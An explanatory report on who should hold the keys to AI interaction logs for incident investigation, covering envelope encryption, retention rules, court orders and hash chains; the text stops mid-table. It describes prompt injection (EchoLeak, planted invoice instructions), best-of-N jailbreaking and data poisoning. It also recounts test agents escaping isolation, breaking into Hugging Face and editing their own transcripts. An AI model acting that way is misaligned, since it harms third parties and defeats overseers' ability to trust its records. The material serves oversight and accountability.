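# Who should hold the keys to AI interaction logs needed for incident investigation

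## What investigators need from AI logs, and what it means to hold the keys

An AI interaction log is the stored record of an AI system's inputs and outputs. A chatbot's log contains the user's prompts and the system's answers. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by operating other software, so its log also contains each tool call (an instruction to another program, such as a mail server or a payments database) and the result. When an AI system causes harm, the log is often the main evidence of how it happened. The log also contains much private and commercial material, because people and companies give these systems their letters, accounts and plans.

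Companies commonly encrypt AI interaction logs, scrambling them so that only someone with the right key can read them. Someone therefore has to decide who gets the key. Candidates include the AI company, which develops the model and serves it to others, and the customer, the organisation that builds on or uses the model. Investigators are anyone with a mandate to establish the cause of an incident, such as a regulator, an accident-investigation body, the police or an outside expert. They need to read the log at some point but seldom store it. The key holder is whichever party can decrypt the log, even if another party stores it.

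### A hypothetical incident at a bank

In a hypothetical case, a bank runs a payments agent on an outside AI company's model. A clerk asks the agent to send the month's reconciliation file to the bank's auditor. The agent emails the file, which contains the names and account details of several thousand account holders, to an address unrelated to the auditor. The bank finds out three days later, when the auditor asks where the file is.

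The bank wants the record to decide whether to switch the agent off. The AI company wants it because other customers use the same model. The account holders want to know whose details went out. The bank supervisor wants to know about the bank's controls. The data protection authority wants to know which personal data left the bank and whether the bank could have prevented it. These interests only partly overlap. The bank would rather not show the AI company its account data, and neither firm has much reason to volunteer evidence against itself.

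Several explanations fit the facts so far. The clerk may have mistyped the address. An invoice that the agent read earlier may have contained hidden instructions to change the auditor's address, an attack known as prompt injection. The agent may have saved a wrong address in its memory weeks ago, or the AI company may have updated the model over the weekend. Each cause would leave traces in a different part of the log.

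| Part of the log | What it holds in the bank's case | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The bank's standing instructions to the agent | Did the bank tell the agent where files may go? |
| User prompts | The clerk's request | Did a person ask for this address? |
| Outside content | The invoices and emails the agent read | Did someone plant an instruction? |
| Memory reads and writes | The saved address, and when the agent saved it | How old is the error, and where did it start? |
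| Reasoning trace | The text the model produced while working out what to do | How did the agent arrive at the address? |
| Tool calls and results | The call to the mail program, the attachment, the reply | What left the bank, and did it arrive? |
| Identity and delegation | The account and permissions the agent used | Should the agent have had the file at all? |
| Model version and settings | The exact model that ran that afternoon | Did an update change the behaviour? |
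| Timestamps and session identifiers | The order of events | Which entries belong together? |

This list follows the research fairly closely. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, defines an agent's trace as everything the agent consumes or produces during a run, from instructions and retrieved documents to memory operations and messages between agents. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) uses input from 23 experts to identify what a record of an attack on an agent needs to contain. Its additions to earlier lists include memory reads and writes, which can expose tampering, and the full chain of delegation from the person or agent that started the task.

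Even a complete trace needs careful reading. Wang and colleagues point out that a false item in memory can cause an action without supporting it. If the log shows that the wrong address came from the agent's memory, that explains the email but does not show that anyone at the bank approved the address.

### What companies would have to keep

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) offers the most detailed proposal on what records to keep. It draws on accident investigation in fields such as aviation and sorts the causes of an incident into three kinds. System factors come from how developers trained and assembled the agent, including the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information the agent encountered. Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice, understand, decide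 or act correctly, though the term does not imply a human-like mind.

They then match each kind of record to the causes it can reveal. User prompts and outside content help identify only contextual factors, and scaffolding logs only system factors. Reasoning traces, the model's outputs and actions, and metadata (timestamps, identifiers) help identify all three types of cause. A bank that kept only its clerks' prompts could check for little more than a typing mistake.

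Ezell and colleagues separate what a company should put in an incident report from what it should retain and hand over if an investigator asks. The report can carry a redacted log, the exact model and system version, and a basic description of the tools. The company should retain far more:

- complete inputs and outputs for the model and for every other component, with timestamps, anonymised user and session identifiers, and location data;
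- change logs for each new version, covering training data, learning methods and scaffolding;
- details of each tool interaction, such as how the agent gained access, what state the tool was in and which errors came up.

They propose that companies keep complete logs for a default period and extend it if an investigation follows. They suggest longer periods where agents help with financial decisions or have access to users' accounts, which would include the bank's agent. In severe cases the investigator may also need supervised access to the model to re-run the incident. They concede that a full investigation may be impossible if the customer has a zero data retention agreement, under which the AI company does not keep prompts and answers after processing a request.

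Ezell and colleagues try the scheme on EchoLeak, a real flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers had found that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant leak confidential data without any action by the user. The public advisories describe the flaw, but Ezell and colleagues could not tell from them whether Copilot had mistaken the planted commands for a trusted request or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. The two failures need different fixes, and to tell which occurred, an investigator would need the email as the system took it in, the intermediate prompts, the outputs, the reasoning traces, and the change logs for Microsoft's defences. One case worked from public documents is weak support for a whole retention policy, but it suggests how little an outsider can determine without the log. The reasoning traces also need caution, because a model's written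 reasoning does not always match the process that produced its answer.

In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) draw a similar list from a review of regulations, standards and company policies. They add organisational records, such as who approved a deployment and which safeguards changed when. They also say that data minimisation, the principle that an organisation should collect no more personal data than its purpose requires, can conflict with traceability by removing detail that investigators need. They leave each organisation to balance the two based on its legal obligations and the system's risk. Pustozerova and colleagues ease the conflict a little by distinguishing the evidence a company logs from the part it discloses, but they too treat the right amount of each as an open research question.

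### Evidence that vanishes, and evidence in pieces

Some of this evidence disappears within seconds. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks nine layers of evidence by how fast they decay. The contents of the processor's memory go first. The assembled context goes next, which is the full text that the model received when it acted, including the system prompt, request and retrieved documents. It is usually lost with the request unless someone logs it. Ordinary server logs, the document stores the agent searches and the agent's saved memory last longer. The model's weights (its trained parameters) and its training data last longest, but they usually stay with the AI company, where the party that first suffers the harm cannot reach them. That party has the short-lived evidence only if it set up recording beforehand.

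Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, tested which records an agent leaves behind. They installed OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent, on a virtual machine, copied the disk after each action and compared successive copies. They found conversations, tool calls with their arguments, and the results, but not the assembled context. OpenClaw also deletes its runtime logs once they are more than 24 hours old. Those logs were one of the few places that listed the tools available to the model. They can also be used to check the transcripts, because a tool call that appears in the runtime log but not in the transcript suggests that someone has edited the transcript. If the bank's agent worked the same way, its runtime logs would have been deleted before the auditor called.

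That is one program on one operating system, and a bank would presumably log more. Their finding that the agent behaved differently from run to run, even with every setting they could control held fixed, probably applies more widely. Given the same request for a reminder, the agent sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a text file, so re-running an incident is a poor substitute for having recorded it.

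The surviving evidence is also scattered. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe an invented case close to the bank's, in which a financial advice firm's assistant, running on another company's model, steers clients towards a fraudulent product and finally makes an unauthorised transaction. The firm holds the prompts, the tool calls and the records of its policy checks. It can show that the checks ran as configured and that a suspicious document in its store does not reproduce the behaviour by itself. The model's provider holds the weights and training data, and traces the steering to poisoned examples in the data it used to fine-tune, or adapt, the model. The regulator starts with the harmful outputs and whatever the firm passes on. It can show a pattern but not a cause, and it later learns that the provider has already updated the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun have not tried their procedure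 on real investigations, but the evidence is divided this way because different parties run different systems.

Tool providers also hold relevant logs. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) observe in *Visibility into AI Agents* that the logs of whoever runs an agent are better for seeing how a tool affected the agent, while the tool provider's logs may be better for seeing what the tool did in the world. The bank's logs could show why the agent wrote the email, and the mail service's logs could show whether anyone received it. Sidhu and colleagues add cloud providers and downstream developers, and conclude that no single actor can see every sign of harm.

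A customer can hold one piece of the log without being able to read it. Gruber and Hilgert note that with models such as Claude and Gemini, the AI company returns only a summary of the model's reasoning, together with an encrypted block that represents the rest. The agent saves the block to the customer's disk, but presumably only the AI company can decrypt it.

### How encryption separates storing from reading

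An encryption program uses a key, which is a long random number, to turn readable text into ciphertext that looks like noise. The same key can turn the ciphertext back into the original text. A common key length is 256 binary digits, which allows about 10^77 possible keys, far too many for anyone to find the right one by trying them all. In practice, an outsider has to get the key to read the text, so protecting the text means protecting the key.

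If a single key encrypted the whole log, any program that needed one entry would be able to read all of them, and replacing the key would mean re-encrypting the entire log. Envelope encryption avoids both problems by using two layers of keys.

1. The logging software generates a fresh random key K, the data key, for this entry alone.
2. It encrypts M with K and gets the ciphertext E_K(M).
3. It sends K to a key service. The service guards a second key, R, which never leaves it, and returns the data key in encrypted form, E_R(K).
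4. The software stores E_K(M) and E_R(K) side by side and erases K from its own memory.
5. Someone who later wants to read the entry sends E_R(K) to the key service. The service checks that person's permission, notes the request, recovers K with R and sends K back. The reader uses K to open the entry.

Whoever controls R controls access to the log, wherever the files are stored. If the AI company stores every session of the bank's agent but the bank controls R, the bank can close the whole log to new readers by withdrawing permission to use R. If the software encrypts K twice, once under the bank's second key and once under an outside body's, either can open the entry alone. If someone destroys the only copy of R, every copy of the log becomes unreadable, including backups.

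Envelope encryption cannot make an entry secret again once someone has decrypted it. It also does not ordinarily hide anything from the AI company while the model is in use. The model must receive the clerk's request in readable form to act on it, so the company's machines handle the plain text at least briefly, even if the log is encrypted afterwards.

### Five powers behind one word

Holding "the keys" to a log may mean having the power to store it, decrypt it, delete it, alter it, or order its disclosure.

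The party that stores the log has custody of it, and can hand over or withhold the files even if it can't read them. Whoever can use the second key can decrypt them. In the bank's case, these could easily be different firms, and an investigator who gets cooperation from only one will have either files they can't decrypt or a key without the files.

The party storing the files can erase them, and the party that controls the second key can destroy the key, with much the same effect. So if the bank alone controlled R, it could destroy evidence that its own instructions were at fault, even though every file remained intact on the AI company's servers. Logs can also be deleted without anyone deciding to delete them, as with OpenClaw's daily clean-up.

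Encryption helps least against alteration. Good encryption software will detect tampering by someone without the key, but not by someone who uses the key to open an entry, change the address in it and encrypt the new version. Detecting that takes other methods, such as linking entries so that a later change breaks the chain. Wang and colleagues found little reporting of such protection in the agent systems they surveyed. The insider might even be the agent itself. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a compromised agent may manipulate its own logs to hide what it did.

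The power to order disclosure comes from law or contract, so the bank supervisor may be able to demand files and keys without holding either. But the recipient of an order can only hand over what it has. If the supervisor orders the AI company to hand over the agent's sessions and the bank controls the second key, the company can comply in full, but the files it delivers will be unreadable without that key.

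### Two ways to fail

An arrangement for keeping logs fails if the wrong people read them. The bank's log holds the account details exposed in the email, along with those from every other task the agent has done, so a leak of the log could be far worse than the incident under investigation. People with legitimate access could also misuse the log. Chan and colleagues argue that as agents take over people's activities, information about the agents may amount to information about the people, which governments or the firms running the agents could use for surveillance. Removing names gives only limited protection because, as Sidhu and colleagues note, attackers can still recover sensitive information from pseudonymised or aggregated data. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest that an attacker could provoke an incident at a rival so that the compulsory report reveals confidential material. They present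 this as a threat to plan for and cite no case of it.

An arrangement also fails if nobody can read the log when an investigator needs it. The key holder may have lost the key, gone out of business or refused to cooperate. The AI company may have kept nothing, or the bank may have kept the prompts but not the assembled context. In the hypothetical case, the supervisor could not then tell a planted instruction from a stale address in memory. The bank would have to guess at the repair, and other customers of the same model might be open to the same attack without knowing it.

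Precautions against losing access to logs tend to make leaks more likely, and vice versa. A spare copy of the second key protects against loss but makes the key easier to steal. A short retention period limits what can leak, but if the bank had kept its log for less than three days, the log would have been gone by the time the auditor called.

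## Logs and keys held by the AI company

AI companies usually store the interaction log, run the key service that holds its encryption keys, and decide which of their staff may read it. Encryption still protects the log from a thief who copies the files and from employees who lack permission to use the key service. It cannot stop the company itself from reading the log, because the company grants the permissions.

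Leaving both logs and keys with the AI company is simple and suits some investigations well. The model has to receive each prompt in readable form, so storing prompts with the company that runs it adds no new party that could leak them. An investigator can serve a court order on one firm and get files that the firm can decrypt. The company can also compare sessions across customers. If an invoice with hidden instructions misled the hypothetical bank's payments agent, the AI company could search for the same text in other customers' sessions, which the bank cannot do.

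The company whose model may have caused the harm also controls most of the evidence about it. Outsiders can examine only the records the company chose to keep, and only if it consents or a court orders their release.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Some organisations use Anthropic's Claude models under zero data retention, but on 9 June 2026 Anthropic stopped allowing this for its most capable models. According to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic keeps the prompts and outputs of "covered models" for 30 days on every platform that offers them. Covered models are those in its Mythos class and any future models it designates as similarly capable. The rule changed nothing for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept, or for organisations using its other models.

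Anthropic's reason is that some attacks show up only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will get past the model's safeguards. Each variation may look like an oddly worded question. Anthropic gives state-sponsored espionage and data extortion as larger examples. A company that discards each request after answering it cannot connect the requests that make up such an attack.

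Anthropic says that, by default, none of its personnel can read the conversations it retains. They can do so only through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags a conversation for potential harm. A small set of approved reviewers can then open the conversation, and software records each access in a log that the reviewers cannot suppress or change. Anthropic automatically deletes the data after 30 days unless its automated systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

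The rule has a large benefit for incident investigators that Anthropic doesn't mention. Gruber and Hilgert could not find the assembled context on their test agent's disk, but the customer's software sends that text to the model as a prompt. A company that keeps whole prompts should therefore have the context for every step the agent took, including the documents the agent retrieved and the tool results it read.

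The exceptions to deletion suit accidents less well. Anthropic wrote the rule to catch misuse, and its automated systems scan for signs of harm. In the bank's case, the clerk's request was ordinary and the agent's output was a routine call to a mail program, so a misuse filter might well not flag either. The bank noticed the accident after three days, when the record would still exist, but the published exceptions do not include a customer's request to keep a session after an accident. The company would delete its copy unless someone with legal authority acted within the month. Ezell and colleagues instead proposed a default retention period that the company extends whenever an investigation follows.

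An investigator would also need to find out how the bank bought the model. If the bank bought it through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's agent platform, the retained data stays in that firm's cloud. If the bank bought it directly from Anthropic, or through a separate service called Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic handles the data. An investigator who didn't check this could demand the log from the wrong company.

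Most outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's account of who has read the log. Anthropic describes its access record as tamper-proof, and eligible organisations can add audit logs that show them when someone opens their data. An account holder whose details were in the bank's file would have access to neither the record nor the audit logs.

### OpenAI's logs and the police

OpenAI keeps far more than a month's worth of logs. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that the company ordinarily holds tens of billions of ChatGPT conversation logs. It deletes some, for instance when users ask it to.

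The AI company that holds the logs also reads some of them and reports some to the police. OpenAI described its policy in *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026). Automated systems flag conversations, and trained staff review them in context. The company notifies law enforcement when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, even if the user has not named all of a target, a method and a time. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, reports the first figure OpenAI has given for referrals under the policy, more than 200 between July and September.

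It is hard to tell from two hundred referrals whether reviewers are careful or miss most of what matters. Rijo points out that OpenAI did not name the countries or agencies that received the referrals, and did not say how many led to arrests or how the total compared with earlier quarters. OpenAI also did not say how many conversations it had screened. It has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to publishing referrals by country.

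One of the two cases that OpenAI linked to as evidence of success raises a question about how the company selects what to disclose. Police in Brazil arrested a farmer whom they accused of using ChatGPT to discuss plans to kill his son and attack police officers. OpenAI had passed information to the FBI, which sent it on to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody before his release with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. Rijo takes this from a Kyrgyz news site that cites the BBC, so the details are not first-hand. If the lawyer is right, the police did not receive the part of the conversation for which OpenAI might have to answer.

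Authorities also request user data from OpenAI. OpenAI's report on government requests gives the totals for the second half of 2025, and its *Trust & transparency* page gives them for the first half of 2026. Authorities use non-content requests to seek information about an account and content requests to seek the conversations.

| Type of request | Received, July–December 2025 | Led to disclosure, July–December 2025 | Received, January–June 2026 |
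|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content | 224 | 146 | 620 |
| Content | 75 | 62 | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 28 |

Content requests almost doubled from one half-year to the next, and OpenAI disclosed data in response to most of those in the first. The numbers are still small for a service of this size. OpenAI made more referrals to police in three months than it received content requests in the previous six months. If most referrals include some of the conversation, police now see more ChatGPT logs selected by OpenAI's staff than logs demanded by an authority.

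### The New York Times orders

The New York Times and other news organisations suing OpenAI for copyright infringement have had the most success in forcing it to open its logs. They want to inspect how people use ChatGPT to produce text that, they argue, infringes their copyrights. The evidence is in ChatGPT's outputs, some of which OpenAI was deleting.

The newspapers raised the deletions with the court in January 2025. According to Law360's *OpenAI: ChatGPT Output Preservation ‘Unprecedented’ Privacy Violation*, the court at first refused to order OpenAI to keep everything. It asked whether the company could instead set aside or anonymise the conversations of users who wanted them deleted. The answer evidently did not satisfy Magistrate Judge Ona Wang. On 13 May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), she ordered OpenAI to preserve and segregate all output logs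 that it would otherwise delete, from then on until further notice. Three days later she denied the company's motion for reconsideration.

OpenAI took its objection to the district judge, Sidney Stein. It argued in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), filed on 3 June, that the order overrode the privacy decisions of hundreds of millions of users and that nothing in the record justified so broad a measure. Stein disagreed, finding it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they might be using the model to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

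The inference is partly reasonable, because people with something to hide have a motive to delete their conversations. But so do people who have asked about an illness or a divorce, and they must greatly outnumber the infringers. None of them was a party to the case. The ongoing duty to preserve conversations lasted until the autumn, when the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), agreed to by both sides, lifted it with some exceptions. Until then, OpenAI had to keep storing conversations that users believed were gone.

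Any company that holds both the files and the keys can receive an order like this. A court can override the company's promise to delete data, and Anthropic's exception for data that the law requires it to keep allows for this. For an investigator, this is one of the arrangement's strengths. A judge could halt deletion with one order to one firm, because no customer had to produce a key.

The preservation order kept the logs in existence, but the newspapers needed a second order to read them. In July 2025 they asked the court for 120 million conversations. OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million, which they accepted. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the newspapers' work. Wang rejected that in November and ordered the company to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million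 ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that Wang found that OpenAI had not explained how this would put users' privacy at risk, given that a protective order already restricted what the newspapers could do with the material. She refused to reconsider in December, and Stein upheld her rulings on 5 January 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes Stein's finding that they were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law".

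Who runs the search matters beyond copyright cases, because whoever chooses the search terms largely decides what counts as evidence. A search for a newspaper's name would miss a conversation in which ChatGPT reproduced an article without naming its source. In an incident investigation, the AI company could likewise define the problem narrowly, perhaps in good faith, and no one outside the company would know what the search had missed.

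In March 2026 Wang told OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs from the period before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Testing today's ChatGPT cannot show how it behaved before the filter, so the old logs may be the only direct evidence. Investigators of any other incident face the same problem once the company has repaired the model.

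The newspapers obtained many conversations, but it took about six months from their motion to the final ruling on the first sample, which was at most 0.2% of OpenAI's holdings. They could also afford a long legal fight with a very large company. They didn't need to know whose conversations they were reading, but someone investigating a particular accident needs to find one specific session, and removing the identifying details could make that impossible.

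### Why claimants often get nothing

*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, by Cen, Ismael and Zheng, examines how companies and public bodies keep evidence from their opponents in past and current disputes over automated systems. It finds that many cases settle or end before trial because the claimant cannot obtain the facts that would decide them.

Cen and colleagues sort the arguments against disclosure into two groups. In the first, the holder of the evidence argues that the claimant has not shown a need for it, because public descriptions of the system are enough, existing studies have already validated the system, or the system did not really make the decision. In the second, the holder argues that disclosure would be wrong even if the claimant needs the evidence, for instance because it is a trade secret. Together these arguments create what Cen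 and colleagues call a "Catch-22", in which claimants must justify access before they can see more of the evidence, but need to see more of it to justify access.

Two American criminal cases show that a defendant's access to source code can depend on the luck of someone having already audited a similar program. Both concerned TrueAllele, a program that helps prosecutors link DNA samples to suspects. In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)*, a California appeal court refused the defendant access to the program's source code, reasoning that the defence's expert already understood the method and that patents and published articles described it. In *State v. Pickett*, a New Jersey court granted access. Pickett's lawyers could justify their request by pointing to FST, another program based on the same method. An audit of FST's code had uncovered a design choice that overstated the likelihood of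 guilt, which no description of the method had revealed.

The New Jersey court was also wary of letting a developer vouch for its own product. TrueAllele's creator had written six of the seven peer-reviewed validation studies and had a financial interest in the program. Cen and colleagues expect similar disputes over AI, where the company that controls a model also writes many of the papers and blog posts about its behaviour.

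Sometimes the evidence no longer exists. In *Mehrara v. Canada*, a visa applicant challenged the use of Chinook, software that displays applicants' details to immigration officers. The authorities deleted its spreadsheets every day. Courts can penalise a party that destroys evidence, but that does not restore the contents, and routine deletion before anyone complains may not be misconduct.

Cen and colleagues call this pattern the "privatization of proof", meaning that private parties who control evidence end up making decisions that should belong to courts. They say claimants typically lack access to models, data, documentation, logs, expertise, computing power and infrastructure. As a remedy, they propose a three-part test for courts that draws on existing ideas of proportionality and feasible alternatives. They suggest that one kind of access can often substitute for another, so a company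 could protect what it considers most sensitive while still giving the claimant enough to work with.

The TrueAllele and Chinook cases concern older software rather than chatbots, and courts will sometimes order AI companies to produce logs in bulk, as the newspapers' success shows. But the Catch-22 is probably worse for individuals. An account holder suing over the bank's misdirected email would have to explain what the AI company's log might prove without having seen any of it.

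In December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had fed the delusions of her son, who killed her and then himself in Connecticut that August. He had posted some of his conversations online, but the complaint alleges that OpenAI declined to give the estate the full history, the Associated Press reported. OpenAI had some reason for caution, since the conversations were the son's and no company should release private chats to everyone who asks. But the estate had to build its claim from the parts he had chosen to publish, while OpenAI could presumably read the rest.

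### State demands after the Hugging Face incident

Unlike private claimants, state attorneys general in the United States can issue subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, before they file a lawsuit. An incident in July 2026 led several of them to use this power against OpenAI.

OpenAI was testing AI agents in what it believed was an isolated environment. The agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI held extensive records of its agents' activity but took about a week to realise what had happened, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the intruder had reached its data. An internal alert went off at OpenAI on 19 July, and on 20 July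 the company found evidence that its own agents were responsible. Holding the logs had not helped, because nobody had looked at the right part of them in time.

On 3 August, 15 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asking the company to preserve eleven categories of material (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). These include everything about the intrusion and OpenAI's discovery of it, records of any earlier break-ins by its agents, and any notes that agents had left for later versions of themselves. The attorneys general also asked OpenAI to keep records of concerns about safeguards, and they demanded protection for whistleblowers. They warned that a court could impose sanctions if the company failed to preserve the material and litigation followed.

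The letter mainly made deletion risky, since OpenAI could hardly claim ignorance afterwards. It did not require the company to hand anything over. The preservation request came within two weeks of OpenAI's public admission, while the newspapers waited more than a year after filing suit for a court to order OpenAI to stop deleting.

The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) reports that California opened its own investigation in September and served an investigative subpoena around the start of October. *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) reports that several states had already sent a subpoena in June about the safety of ChatGPT's users, and that OpenAI promised to respond "constructively".

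California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was not satisfied with OpenAI's response to subpoenas and sued the company on 16 November. According to the complaint, as quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), OpenAI provided public information, "self-serving blog posts", and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications with high-level descriptions of selected incidents. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI withheld details of the full range of incidents it knew about.

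Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and would keep working constructively with Bonta's office. The complaint is one side's account, and no court has yet ruled on it. Part of the gap may also have an innocent explanation, since the lawsuit came barely six weeks after the subpoena was announced, and a company can take longer than that to collect and review a large body of records. But if Bonta's description is broadly right, a state with legal power to demand evidence had received almost nothing from the log itself.

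### Three outside investigators at OpenAI

By then, three outsiders had read a large part of it. OpenAI had invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research nonprofit, to examine the Hugging Face incident. Their investigation is the best test so far of how much an AI company will voluntarily show independent investigators. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the work and its terms.

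Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and published on 26 August. They were to spend two days at OpenAI's premises, but the company invited them back twice to deal with gaps in the data, so they spent six days there in all. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its GPT-5.6 Sol model for the analysis, and they estimate that they used about $400,000 worth.

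OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data the investigators reviewed came from 7 July or later. The agreement listed seven questions, covering which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions or worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed. The first six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, about the test.

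The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems directly, so they asked for data and the company's staff supplied it. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's run and its written reasoning, and about 1.2 million entries from a shared file store that the agents had used as a message board. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the main model involved in the incident, which OpenAI told them was also unavailable to its own researchers.

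For the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. This had the same weakness that the newspapers had objected to in their case, that the company chose the search. On the third visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for any agent that had used the message board, some of which overlapped with the earlier set. To test the collection, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Most of the transcripts had small pieces missing, so they estimated that they could read a little over 90% of that activity.

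This check worked because the investigators had two separate records of the same events, but it could not show whether OpenAI had removed anything from both. OpenAI assured the investigators that the transcripts were unredacted, and they noticed no sign to the contrary. Another weakness of the records, not caused by OpenAI, was that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined.

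Many of the transcripts were also far too long for three people to read in six days, so the investigators handed much of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol agents and checked samples of the results. They found errors, some of which they had missed for a while, and they expect that others remain. Sol was also one of the two models that had taken part in the incident. The investigators saw no case of Sol lying about the transcripts, but they were not confident that they would have caught one. Cen and colleagues' point about expertise and computing power applies here. Few claimants could have made sense of this log even if a court had granted them all of it, and the investigators did so with a large amount of computing power donated by the company under investigation.

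OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, except for a high-level description of the scope and terms. When it did, OpenAI and the investigators tried to agree on wording to describe the kind of information removed. The investigators state that, apart from redactions they mention in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. One of those redactions concerns how OpenAI had trained and used the main model. Ezell and colleagues would class that information as a system factor, and it could help explain why the agents behaved as they did.

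The agreement can be criticised for what it left out. The investigators were not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion had gone, or whether the company's own inquiry and planned repairs were adequate. They also did not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, or how training had produced the behaviour. A regulator would probably want to start with several of these questions. Axios describes the outside inquiry as covering only a narrow slice of the episode, and the dates support that. The inquiry did not cover the agents' use of unsanctioned message boards during training as early as May, or the continued compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July, both of which OpenAI had disclosed. OpenAI's own 37-page report, published the same day, covered the period before and after more fully, but Forlini notes that it omitted the specific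 prompt researchers had given the agents. The outside investigators had not seen that report before publication and did not check its claims.

Duball reports that by 30 September OpenAI had notified 100 outside organisations about misaligned activity by its models. An inquiry with a broader mandate might have revealed some of this wider pattern in August, although OpenAI was still investigating then and may not have known its full extent.

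Wijk and colleagues took a more favourable view of their access. They called the exercise "an excellent precedent" for outside investigation of such incidents, and thought it very valuable that OpenAI had brought in independent researchers early. Their view was reasonable, since they received over a thousand unredacted transcripts with raw reasoning, which outsiders seldom see. When they found the data inadequate, OpenAI gave them more, and they substantially revised their findings after each return visit. They also described the limits of their work at length, so readers can judge the terms of their access.

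The investigation seems to have been thorough on the questions it covered. The main weakness of its terms was that they let OpenAI choose most of those questions. The three guests had no legal powers, yet they got much more than California says it got with a subpoena. The most likely reason is that OpenAI could limit what the guests examined and edit what they published, whereas an attorney general could use the same records to sue. An AI company that holds its own log has the least reason to open it to investigators who could penalise it.

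Investigators' access to logs can be fragile even when the company cooperates. In the autumn OpenAI fired three safety employees for what it called mishandling sensitive information outside company procedures. According to Duball, one of them had been OpenAI's point of contact with METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face review. The Associated Press reported in October that the three dispute the company's account. Whoever is right, the investigators had reached the log through an employee whom OpenAI could dismiss.

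## Showing that a log is complete and unaltered

An investigator who gains access to a log still needs to check that it is complete and unaltered. Encryption does little to show this, because a key holder can rewrite entries, and a storage firm without the key can still delete files or replace the latest copy with an older one.

A company's own log is therefore more credible when it implicates the company than when it clears it. An investigator can probably believe a log showing that the AI company's weekend update caused the misdirected email, because the company had no reason to invent that. But if the log clears the company, the investigator has only the company's word that nobody edited the file. The company may not know, since agents can alter records too, as they did with some of the Hugging Face transcripts. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, traces the problem to the usual way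 of monitoring agents, in which the software that acts also writes the record of its actions.

A tamper-evident log does not prevent changes or deletions, but it lets a reader detect them afterwards.

### Linking entries in a hash chain

Tamper-evident logs rely on a hash function, H, which turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length value called the digest. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32-byte digests. The same data always gives the same digest, and changing one character gives a very different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share a digest.

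In a hash chain, each digest covers both the current entry and the digest before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1) followed by entry i)

The first calculation uses an agreed starting value for h(0), such as a row of zeros. Suppose the bank's log has four entries and someone later changes the address in entry 2. The digests below are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Entry | What it records | Original digest | Digest after the change |
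|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The clerk asks the agent to send the file | 7c1e | 7c1e |
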